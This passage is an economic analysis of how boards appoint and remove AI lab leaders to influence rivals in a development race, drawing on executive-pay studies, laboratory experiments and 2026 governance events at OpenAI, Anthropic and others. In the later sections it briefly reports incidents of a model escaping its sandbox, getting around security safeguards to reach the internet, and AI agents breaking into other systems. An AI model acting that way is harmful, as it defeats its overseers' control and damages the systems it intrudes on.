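The board's power to dismiss a leader works much like secret renegotiation. In the first small race model, once the rival has settled on a speed, a leader with a taste for speed of t costs the owner t²/2 compared with a leader who shares the owner's goals. If removing the leader costs D, the owner will keep the leader only when

$$|t| \le \sqrt{2D}$$

The rival can do this calculation too, so it won't expect a leader outside this range to last. With a slope of −0.4, both owners wanted aggressive leaders with a t of 1.03, and the rival will expect them to last only if removal costs at least 0.53. With a slope of +0.4, the cautious leaders had a t of −0.73, so removal must cost at least 0.26. If removal costs only 0.1, the rival will expect a leader to last only if t is between −0.45 and 0.45.

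The same formula gives the range of mistakes an owner will tolerate. If removal costs 0.53, the owner will also keep a leader who turns out to have a t of −1.03, even though the owner wanted someone aggressive. Making a leader harder to remove means the appointment can commit the owner more strongly, but it also means the leader can depart further from what the owner intended.

Making it moderately difficult to remove a leader reduces the problem. If removal lowers the owner's payoff by 0.6, the owner would keep the intended leader but dismiss someone with a t of 3, who lowers it by 4.5. In practice, a board can't set the difficulty of removal so precisely. Its legal powers are also a poor guide to that difficulty. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but reinstated him within days.

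The board's temptation to remove a leader can also change during the race. If the danger grows, an aggressive leader becomes worse for the owner, so the rival may expect the board to replace that leader before a disaster. A cautious leader is most likely to be removed when the lab is close to winning, because the board then gives up more by holding back. A rival that expects this has little reason to slow down now.

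A board could protect its leader from dismissal for a limited time, because the commitment only has to last as long as the decisions it is meant to influence. If a rival is deciding whether to start an 18-month project, for example, a leader with a secure two-year term may influence that decision as much as one appointed for life. The board would regain control sooner, though it still couldn't replace a bad leader for two years.

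A charter could also limit the grounds for dismissal. If the board may dismiss a leader for dishonesty but not for moving too fast or too slowly, rivals can rely on the leader's pace while the board keeps some protection against misconduct. The board has no protection, however, if it has misjudged the leader's attitude to speed. A board that wanted a change of pace might find a reason to call the leader dishonest, so rivals would need some confidence in whoever enforced the charter.

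### Disclosure can speed up a race

A rule that makes labs disclose more about their leaders could strengthen commitments to race as well as commitments to hold back. The table extends the first small race model by adding a probability that both appointments become public before the race. If they stay private, each lab must act on the kind of leader it expects the other lab's owner to have chosen.

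| Chance that the appointments become public | Substitutes (g = −0.4): speed and payoff | Complements (g = +0.4): speed and payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.71 and 3.83 | 1.67 and 3.06 |
| 50% | 1.09 and 2.83 | 1.10 and 3.78 |
| 100% | 1.45 and 1.65 | 0.45 and 4.52 |

When appointments always stay secret, each owner chooses a leader who shares the owner's goals, as in Katz's result. As publicity becomes more likely, owners choose more aggressive leaders if the labs' speeds are strategic substitutes, which makes the race faster, and more cautious leaders if they are strategic complements, which makes it slower. In this model, the commitment weakens gradually as publicity becomes less likely, rather than being lost suddenly as Bagwell found, because any news that comes out is true.

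A rule like the one the United States adopted in 2006, which made companies disclose more about executive pay, could have either effect. So could publishing the terms for removing a chief executive. If a charter makes the chief executive hard to dismiss, rivals have more reason to believe that a cautious leader will stay cautious and that an aggressive one will keep racing.

An owner acting alone gains from publicity in both cases, because the rival can respond only to a leader it knows about. So a lab's willingness to publicise its leader's views isn't evidence that publicity will make the race safer. Weak disclosure rules wouldn't hide aggressive leaders, who can make their intentions clear through interviews and early launches.

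## Evidence from executive pay and economic experiments

If owners design pay partly to influence rivals, they should do so more once rivals can see it. A disclosure rule that the United States adopted in 2006 let economists test this. Bloomfield (2021), in *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment*, found that companies that compete on quantity and have large market shares responded to the rule by adding revenue-based pay for their chief executives. Production spending rose and profit margins fell at about the same time, as the theory predicts when several owners give their managers aggressive incentives.

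### The 2006 disclosure rule

Listed companies already had to publish how much they paid their top executives. The new rule also required them to explain how they set the amount, including the targets an executive had to meet and the pay for meeting them. Companies had always been free to publish such details, but few did, and rivals had little reason to trust those that did. Bloomfield cites research showing that between 1993 and 2003 companies routinely departed from pay plans they had announced voluntarily.

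An earlier version of the work, *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield, 2018), studied 866 companies from 2002 to 2009. For each year, it recorded whether the chief executive had any pay that depended on a sales target. This shows when a company started using such pay, but not whether companies that already used it gave it more weight after the rule.

The hard part was sorting industries by whether their companies compete on quantity, which makes their actions strategic substitutes, or on price, which makes them strategic complements. Bloomfield's main method, adapted from the economist Kedia, uses quarterly accounts to estimate whether a company gains less from expanding when its rivals' sales are higher. If so, the industry counts as competing on quantity. Two cruder methods served as checks. One puts an industry in the quantity group if land, factories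 and equipment make up a large share of its assets, because companies with such assets can't change output quickly. The other puts an industry in the price group only if it spends heavily on both research and advertising, since its companies are presumably trying to differentiate their products.

The three methods agree on only 21 of 48 industries. They disagree about computers and business services, which are probably the closest groups to AI labs. Bloomfield's main result holds under all three, and the two cruder methods are almost unrelated to each other, so they are unlikely to share a mistake. This makes the average result across industries more credible, but it wouldn't help a board work out which kind of market it is in.

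### How much pay changed

In their first year under the rule, about 10% of companies in the quantity industries adopted revenue-based pay for the first time. The figure was more than 15% for companies with above-median market shares and less than 7% for the rest. This fits the theory, because a small company has little influence over its rivals however it pays its chief executive.

The change looks smaller among companies with data for all eight years. Until 2005, about 15% of both the larger and the smaller quantity competitors used revenue-based pay. In 2006, 21% of the larger ones and 14% of the smaller ones did. Most of the larger companies therefore still had no such pay, although in the basic model every owner in such a market would use it.

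The timing is the most convincing part of the evidence. Companies whose financial year ended in December had to comply for 2006, and most others had another year to do so. Among the larger quantity competitors, use of revenue-based pay rose by 10 percentage points in 2006 at the companies that had to comply. It didn't change at the others until a year later, when it rose by about 12 points. Bloomfield found no similar pattern among price competitors.

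In theory, price competitors should move away from sales incentives once rivals can see those incentives. Larger price competitors did move slightly in that direction compared with smaller ones, but the effect was barely significant under two of the three sorting methods and absent under the third.

### Ordinary reasons for revenue-based pay

Owners may have reasons for revenue-based pay that are unrelated to rivals. If a company's costs swing unpredictably, for example, basing the chief executive's pay on revenue protects the executive from a risk they can't control. Bloomfield acknowledges in a summary of the work that ordinary agency theory explains many pay practices very well.

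But if costs had become more volatile around 2006, other parts of pay should have changed too. Bloomfield found no matching change in the use of earnings or cash-flow targets, or in the share of total pay beyond salary. The result also held when Bloomfield allowed each industry to have its own trend and its own response to the rule. A large company might also have preferred simple targets once shareholders could read about them, but that preference should have affected price competitors just as much.

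Revenue-based pay seems to have influenced executives. Those who received it were about ten times as likely to narrowly reach a revenue target as to narrowly miss it. Companies that adopted this kind of pay also had production costs about 5% higher relative to their size, whether or not rivals could see the pay terms.

The evidence that rivals backed off is weaker. After the rule, quantity competitors spent less on production when more of their rivals had revenue-based pay, and before the rule there was no such link. Bloomfield reports a 2.6% reduction in production costs for a one-standard-deviation increase in rivals' use of such pay, a fairly typical difference between companies. But that number matches the gap between the estimates for quantity competitors and price competitors. For quantity competitors alone, the same estimates imply a reduction of only about 0.9%, or 1.5% with controls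 for industry and year. Bloomfield also warns that these results don't establish cause and effect, since companies choose their pay plans for reasons that could also affect production.

Overall, the study gives good evidence that some boards adjust pay with rivals in mind, and much less evidence that they gain from it.

### Pay linked to market share or a rival's success

Some companies reward executives directly for market share. In *Strategic incentives for market share*, Ritz (2005) quotes shareholder reports from General Motors, Ford, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch that list market share among the factors in executive pay. General Motors' board described its targets for 2003 as "very aggressive". Ritz admits these examples are selective. They also don't show that the boards had a strategic motive, because market share is a convenient way to judge managers without rewarding them for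 an industry-wide boom.

An owner could also link pay to a competitor's profits, as in Miller and Pazgal's model. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 1999, reached a similar result and used it to predict how pay should differ between industries. Suppose that a firm loses b sales for each unit it adds to its price and gains a sales for each unit its rival adds. For each unit of weight on the manager's own firm, the best weight on the rival's profit is

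$$\frac{a}{2b-a}$$

In the earlier price example, b was 2 and a was 1, so the weight is one third. If customers switched more easily and a rose to 1.5, the weight would be 0.6. As the products become almost identical, the weight approaches 1, and the manager cares about both firms almost equally.

Aggarwal and Samwick compared the pay of American executives across manufacturing industries, using each industry's concentration to measure competition. In more competitive industries, pay depended less on the performance of the executive's own firm relative to how much it depended on the performance of rivals, as the formula predicts. They found no support for the quantity-competition version of their model, in which managers should earn less when rivals do well.

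There are reasons to doubt that owners intended this. Bloomfield points out that the study compares industries that may differ in many ways, rather than using an outside change that made strategic pay more or less useful. Executives may also get better job offers when their industry does well, so a company might have to raise pay just to keep them. And the data come from before 2006, when rivals could learn little about pay terms. If Katz is right about unseen contracts, strategic pay should have had little effect then.

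Aggarwal and Samwick also consider managers who divide their own wealth between shares in their firm and shares in its rival. In their model of price competition, managers split their wealth equally between the two, and the firms maximise their joint profit. In the earlier price example, both firms would then charge the cartel price of 6.

### Investors who own several competitors

Investors with stakes in competing companies have a similar reason to want less competition. In the first small race model, such investors chose more cautious leaders. Data on large shareholders suggest that they rarely act this way, at least on pay.

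Bloomfield, Friedman and Kim (2024), in *Common Ownership, Executive Compensation, and Product Market Competition*, modelled owners with stakes in several competitors and predicted that such owners would use less revenue-based pay. Overlapping ownership was common in 2015, when the asset managers BlackRock and Vanguard were both among the five largest owners of more than half of the listed companies in the United States and Canada.

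Bloomfield and colleagues found either no link between common ownership and revenue-based pay or a slightly positive one. They also studied mergers between financial institutions, which can give two competing companies a common owner without anyone having chosen those companies for that purpose. Revenue-based pay didn't fall after these mergers, and mutual funds didn't vote on executive pay in a way that would have softened competition. The estimates were precise enough to rule out a large effect, except in a small group of companies with extremely concentrated owners.

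In *Executive Incentives Under Common Ownership*, Schneider found that companies in which BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held larger direct stakes were more likely to reward executives for beating competitors, even when the three investors also owned shares in those competitors. The proportion of companies using such pay rose from under a third in 2010 to nearly two thirds by 2021. Schneider suggests that the three investors may favour pay for performance, or may want to avoid appearing to encourage collusion.

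Other economists disagree about common ownership. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer and colleagues (2016) propose that common ownership affects competition through managers' incentives. They report that top managers' pay is less sensitive to performance where large investors hold bigger stakes in competitors. This can be true even if common owners don't reduce revenue-based pay. A manager with weak incentives of every kind may compete less fiercely, rather like Dixon's lazy manager, even if the board hasn't chosen a different target.

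### Owners who avoid sales bonuses

In a laboratory, researchers can set the type of competition and show everyone the contracts. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play owners and managers in two-firm markets. The price was 60 minus total output, and production cost nothing. In every one of 15 "years", the owners each chose between a contract that rewarded profit and one that added a sales bonus. All four players in a market saw which contracts the owners had chosen, and the managers then decided how much to produce.

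In theory, if both managers cared only about profit, each firm would make 20 units and earn 400. If only one owner offered the bonus, that owner's firm would make 28 units and earn 448, while its rival would cut back to 16. Both owners should therefore offer the bonus, although each would then earn only 288. Players in one group faced the same competitor throughout, while players in two other groups got a new one each year. In two of the groups, managers chose output four times a year, to give them time to learn.

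| | Owners' choices that included a bonus | Output with a bonus, against a rival without one | Output of that rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 100% | 28 | 16 |
| Same competitor, four choices a year | 18% | 24.3 | 23.0 |
| New competitor each year, four choices | 16% | 23.9 | 21.5 |
| New competitor each year, one choice | 27% | 26.3 | 20.6 |

Owners had good reason to avoid the bonus, because the rival manager didn't back off. In the group with fixed competitors, an owner earned 293 on average when only that owner offered a bonus, compared with a little over 400 when neither did. Owners seemed to learn this. In the group that changed competitors but made four choices a year, no owner offered a bonus in the last five years.

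Huck and colleagues attribute the rival managers' stubbornness to a dislike of earning less than the other side. They suggest the theory might work better between firms with unequal costs, where players would expect some inequality anyway. Executives who answer to a board might also be less willing than students to give up profit out of resentment, though a chief executive with a strong sense of rivalry could easily do the same.

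### Owners who choose competitive agents

A later experiment found more support for aggressive delegation, but little for cautious delegation. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes*, recruited 180 people at Tilburg University. Each owner chose a number λ between 0 and 2, and the owner's agent then earned

$$\lambda \times \text{own owner's payoff} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{other owner's payoff}$$

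An agent with a λ of 1 wants exactly what the owner wants. With a higher λ, the agent wants the other owner to do badly, and with a lower λ, the agent wants both owners to do well. Everyone saw both λ values before the agents acted. Each λ lasted three rounds, and players met new opponents from round to round.

Half of the sessions used strategic substitutes, with reaction curves of slope −0.4, and half used strategic complements, with slope +0.4. The first small race model used the same slopes.

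| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted λ | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Average λ chosen | 1.38 | 1.19 |
| Owner's payoff if both choose λ = 1 | 73.5 | 44.4 |
| Owner's predicted payoff | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Owner's actual payoff | 64.5 | 44.6 |

Under strategic substitutes, owners' average choice almost exactly matched the prediction, and it lost them money, also as predicted. Under strategic complements, owners should have chosen cooperative agents and earned about 50% more than without delegation. Instead, about 60% of their choices made agents more competitive, and the owners gained almost nothing. The published version, *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (2025), reports the same pattern.

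Potters and Yang's explanation is that agents under complements already cooperated more than their incentives gave them reason to, so owners had less need to encourage cooperation. They calculate that, given how the agents actually behaved, the best λ would have been 1.10 under complements and 1.16 under substitutes.

That calculation also weakens the apparent success under substitutes. By Potters and Yang's formulas, when the other side's agents faced a more competitive opponent, they cut back less than a third as much as they should have, so owners had less to gain from competitive agents than the theory predicts. Yet owners went well beyond 1.16, and many may simply have wanted to beat the other owner. The better evidence for strategic delegation is that owners chose more competitive agents under substitutes than under complements.

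It isn't obvious why these owners delegated aggressively when those in Berlin did not. Potters and Yang saw some of the same stubbornness among agents in a weak position, but not enough to make competitive incentives a clear mistake. They also mention an experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues in which owners made managers more aggressive by paying them less when competitors earned more.

Owners may also hesitate if they aren't sure how a manager will respond to a contract. Du, Heywood and Ye (2013), in *Strategic delegation in an experimental mixed duopoly*, found that owners gave sales the predicted weight only when a robot played the manager. Yang (2021), in *Experiments on the hold-up problem and delegation*, studied a different kind of game, in which players could lose the return on an investment to a partner who bargained hard afterwards. An investor could guard against this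 by using a delegate with an incentive to refuse bad offers, and the partner could reassure the investor by using a delegate with an incentive not to make them. Contracts created these incentives in only about 40% of interactions, but players invested more in those interactions.

### What carries over to AI labs

The few leading AI labs resemble the companies that responded most to the 2006 rule, because each is large enough for its rivals to care what it does. But those companies changed a chief executive's pay, often that of one they already had, and none of these studies examines an owner choosing between an aggressive and a cautious person. A new bonus might change a hired manager's plans, but it would probably matter much less to a founder who already owns a large part of the lab, and the board may be unable to replace that founder.

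The rule also applies only to listed companies. Bloomfield found no sign of strategic pay before 2006, even though companies could have announced their pay plans voluntarily. A private lab that announced its chief executive's targets would have the same trouble making rivals believe them. Rivals could judge its leader by past decisions, but the studies of pay can't show how strongly they would react to that record.

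Boards of AI labs will also have far less practice than the players in these experiments. Only 8 of the 36 Berlin owners offered a sales bonus in the first year, so inexperience alone doesn't seem to make owners delegate aggressively. At Tilburg, the average λ under complements did not fall towards 0.6 over 21 rounds. A board might therefore never discover the benefit of a cautious leader, even if it could repeat its choice.

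Many of the race models imply that labs' speeds are strategic complements, in which case cautious leaders would help both owners and reduce the danger. There is very little evidence that owners appoint such leaders for strategic reasons. However, the players in the Tilburg experiment risked only a smaller payment, and their agents faced no risk of disaster. A board that worries about a catastrophe may choose a cautious leader even if it doesn't expect the rival to respond.

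## How AI labs appoint and keep their leaders

A board can use a leader to influence rivals only if it controls the appointment. At Meta and xAI, the leader controls his own appointment. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds about 60% of its votes. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026, and holds most of SpaceX's votes. Either man could put someone with different goals in charge of AI research, but rivals would know that he could overrule that person at any time.

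| Lab | Who appoints and removes the leader | Who has power over the appointers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the whole board |
| Anthropic | The company's board | A trust elects most directors, and seven co-founders control the vote on the rest |
| Google DeepMind | The management of its parent company, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's co-founders, hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes |
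| Meta | The company's board | Zuckerberg |
| xAI | The management of SpaceX | Musk |

OpenAI and Anthropic come closest to the theory's assumption that the owner and the leader are separate. In both companies, though, the people with the legal right to choose a leader share their power with others.

### OpenAI's foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a type of company that pledges to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the shares after the change, slightly less than Microsoft, but it appoints all the directors and can remove them at any time. Under OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general of Delaware, directors must consider only the company's mission on questions of safety and security.

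The Foundation had the formal power to replace the company's board, and a new board could replace Sam Altman, the chief executive. But the Foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, including Altman, so the Foundation provided little independent check on the company's leadership.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had clear legal power over Altman in 2023 too. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had no seat on it. On 17 November the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two days later it chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear had publicly favoured slowing AI development, so OpenAI briefly had a leader with a reputation for caution.

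More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them along with Altman. According to a comment on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, a 2024 research proposal, the threat worked because Microsoft could have used the staff to rebuild OpenAI's products as its own, even though it seemed to have no formal control over the company. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

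OpenAI's board probably wasn't trying to make a strategic appointment when it replaced Altman with Shear. Shear wrote at the time that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The board's public explanation concerned Altman's honesty, and a board that can't trust its chief executive's reports has an ordinary agency problem. One director, Helen Toner, did know that outsiders study such choices, because she had just co-written a paper on how AI companies signal their intentions. It presented Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude more favourably than OpenAI's release of ChatGPT.

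According to news reports, the board also approached Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, about replacing Altman and merging the two companies. Amodei declined. The blog essay *Two Anthropics* cites the events of November 2023 as the strongest outside evidence that Anthropic's talk of a mission is more than positioning. If Amodei had accepted, the appointment and merger would have ended the race between the two labs, a more direct way to deal with a rival than trying to frighten or reassure it.

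The episode is an imperfect test of whether a board can change a lab's type. The board never asked staff to accept a slower OpenAI, so their revolt doesn't show they would have refused one. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's departure put that deal at risk. The board might have kept Shear if it had explained itself better. Still, rivals could see that Altman was much harder to remove than OpenAI's rules implied. The 2025 reorganisation hasn't changed that, because staff can still leave.

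### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes the arrangement as set out in the company's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one special share with no financial value and no expiry date. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, use the share to elect a majority of the board.

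Another special share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, including the election of the other directors. Seven co-founders, including Amodei, own the company that holds this share. An eighth, Ben Mann, is not in the group (Dina 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). If a majority of the seven can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

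Each of the seven also owns about 240 million ordinary shares. By the figures in Lichtenberg's account, that is roughly 1.4% of Anthropic each, or 10% together. They have all pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% together but the same 50.1% of the vote. An investor who wanted a different leader would therefore find it hard to outvote them, and perhaps hard to tempt them with money.

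The trust's directors could in principle dismiss Amodei. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, Anthropic has given its staff a formal version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. A rival trying to predict who will lead Anthropic should watch the founders and staff at least as closely as the trustees.

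If the founders left, a rival would also struggle to guess from the trustees' backgrounds whether they would choose a chief executive who would race or one who would hold back. The four trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

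Google owns shares in Anthropic, and its parent company controls DeepMind. In the first small race model, an owner who also held a stake in a rival lab wanted a more cautious leader than an owner who didn't. Google could act on that motive at DeepMind, but its special class of Anthropic shares has no vote except where the law requires one.

A leader could also lose control through a takeover. Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), law professor Stavros Gadinis compares it with Twitter. He argues that Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Musk's very high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other factors. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

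None of this shows that Anthropic protects its leader to impress rivals, since founders of technology companies often keep control when they sell shares. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

### From Davos to the November delay

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In Fudenberg and Koh's trust model, a firm has to believe its rival is able to stop. Both men were describing themselves as leaders of that kind, though they gave up nothing by saying so.

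In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing more powerful models, and dropped an unconditional promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' dangers. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. This fits what Amodei had said at Davos, since he too wanted restraint that others would share. The change also gave rivals reason not to count on Anthropic stopping first.

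By the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international system that could slow development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that progress might soon have to slow, but that no lab could risk slowing down alone. By then, Altman had talked about discussing the "need" to slow down.

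Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk expressed support.

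Anthropic's filing the following month was more guarded. According to Mowshowitz, the company would let independent evaluators work inside it but would not pace frontier development on its own. He also found that its core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed a model on its own. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic had moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company was also moving more than 100 additional people to safety work, according to Yicai's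 *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. It would be half of a three-month lead. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose racing scenario Gan used, has a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but thinks it is slightly too low.

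Both can be right, because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits. The next model may arrive weeks late without much change to the date when AI becomes dangerous. Amodei also announced an experiment that would probably matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

| Measure | Estimated median effect |
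|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months later, and about 3.5–5 months later |

For a rival judging Amodei's character, the delay is better evidence than the remarks at Davos, because Anthropic could lose customers over it. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that it came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Public shareholders who disliked the delay could sell their shares, but they didn't have the votes to replace the board. In the theory's terms, Amodei could risk looking cautious because he was hard to remove.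 He also said Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary, but outsiders can't easily check what standard it is waiting to meet.

### Whether rivals responded

The clearest response came in September and concerned openness rather than speed. In the first pacing essay, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic's offer included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings. Within a day, Altman wrote that OpenAI would do the same. Musk posted "Dario is right" but didn't match the promise.

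One lab's safety promise therefore quickly led another to make a similar one, as we would expect if such promises were strategic complements. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down. Altman also wrote that pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks, so OpenAI might have made the promise soon anyway. He says he accepts the downsides of more safety work in order to maintain confidence that American companies are developing AI responsibly (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

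The evidence on speed is harder to interpret. In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI announced its pause days later, so OpenAI wasn't copying a cautious rival. By early September, Fortune (2026) was reporting training pauses at both companies. Anthropic may have followed OpenAI, but both companies were also dealing with incidents in which AI agents had broken into other systems. According to Fortune, the two were now competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

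Anthropic's November delay did not prompt a matching one at OpenAI. Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. OpenAI described that delay as a real competitive disadvantage, but the security incident explains the delay better than anything Anthropic did.

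A delay in training takes longer to plan than a promise about evaluators, so a response to the November announcement could still come. Competition law may also make joint restraint harder. Amodei has asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let rival labs discuss safety, and Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004. One advantage of delegation over an agreement is that a lab can appoint a cautious leader without discussing it with rival labs.

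Some critics suspect that calls to slow down have a commercial motive. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh mention warnings that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of leading companies. A rival that took this view would see the calls as a business strategy and learn little from them about how the companies' leaders would behave in an emergency.

A lab's pace can also change a lot under the same leader. Altman led OpenAI when it released ChatGPT in 2022 and when it paused training in 2026. Amodei led Anthropic when it dropped its promise to pause and when, nine months later, it delayed a model. A board that chose either man because it expected him to be consistently aggressive or cautious could have badly misjudged what he would do next.

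### Looking for strategic selection

There is no documented case of an owner appointing a leader at any of these five labs to change a rival's behaviour. Boards rarely publish their discussions, so they may have had this motive without saying so, but it should have left some evidence.

An owner who chose a leader to influence rivals would probably discuss the candidate's effect on them, at least in private. Labs give quite different reasons in public. When Anthropic added Vas Narasimhan to its board, its president, Daniela Amodei, praised his experience of bringing more than 35 new medicines through a heavily regulated industry. Narasimhan doesn't lead the lab, but his appointment gave directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board. The announcement concentrated on his competence, whereas a company trying to influence its rivals would have wanted to advertise his views on the pace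 of development.

The timing of appointments could also suggest strategic choice, if owners tended to change leaders soon after a rival changed theirs or pulled ahead. But there are few appointments to examine, because Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Zuckerberg all helped found the labs or companies they lead, and none has had a lasting replacement. Appointments below the top offer a little more evidence. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged its two main AI research groups under Hassabis. In 2025, after a disappointing model release from Meta, Zuckerberg hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead Meta's AI work.

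Google and Meta both made their changes under pressure from rivals, as strategic selection would predict. But a company that is falling behind has good reason to reorganise even if its competitors never find out who is in charge. Google's management presented the merger as a way to speed up progress. Dixit's model suggests that an underdog's owner should commit to less effort, which neither company seems to have wanted.

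Pay is a third possible source of evidence. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Anthropic's founders own shares, which reward them for the value of the whole company and don't favour sales over profit. Neither arrangement resembles the contracts in the oligopoly models, though these leaders may have other incentives.

### Other explanations for who leads the labs

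Founders don't need a board to appoint them. Amodei and several colleagues, for example, left OpenAI and started Anthropic. People who think a lab is moving too fast or too slowly can often raise money to start their own. Differences between leaders may therefore come mainly from disagreements among researchers rather than from owners' plans.

Anthropic's founders did, however, set out to change how their rivals behave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in that practice "almost without fail". This is the closest any of these labs comes to the strategic motive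 in the theory, but the founders chose this strategy for their own company, and no separate owner picked Amodei to carry it out.

The strategy may also make rivals faster. Amodei admits that it works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic causes other labs to race on capability as well as on safety. This objection seems fair, because a rival can copy Anthropic's safety practices and still respond to its newest model by training a better one.

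Investors may prefer bold founders because a fund can't lose more than its stake but can gain many times that amount, whether or not boldness frightens competitors. Suppose a fund puts £10 million into each of ten start-ups. It can lose everything on nine of them and still double its money if the tenth returns twenty times its investment. The fund may therefore favour people who take large risks, even if the extra danger falls on everyone else. This could easily produce aggressive leaders at several labs at once. But it's unclear how much investors influence a lab's decisions after they invest, and *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* treats this as an open question. At Anthropic, investors now control only a minority of the votes.

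Recruitment gives labs another reason to keep a particular leader. OpenAI's staff were willing to follow Altman to Microsoft, and Amodei reports that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. A board might keep a cautious leader because good researchers want to work for that person, even if no rival slows down in response. Mowshowitz adds that candidates may exaggerate their enthusiasm for a lab's values to fit in, which could mislead the lab and the rivals that hear about it.

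Finally, a gap between a leader's goals and the board's may be an ordinary agency problem, which fits the dismissal of Altman better than strategic selection does. The directors complained that they couldn't rely on what he told them, and their attempt to remove him failed. Rivals may still plan around such a leader's reputation, so it can help or hurt a lab even though nobody chose him for it.
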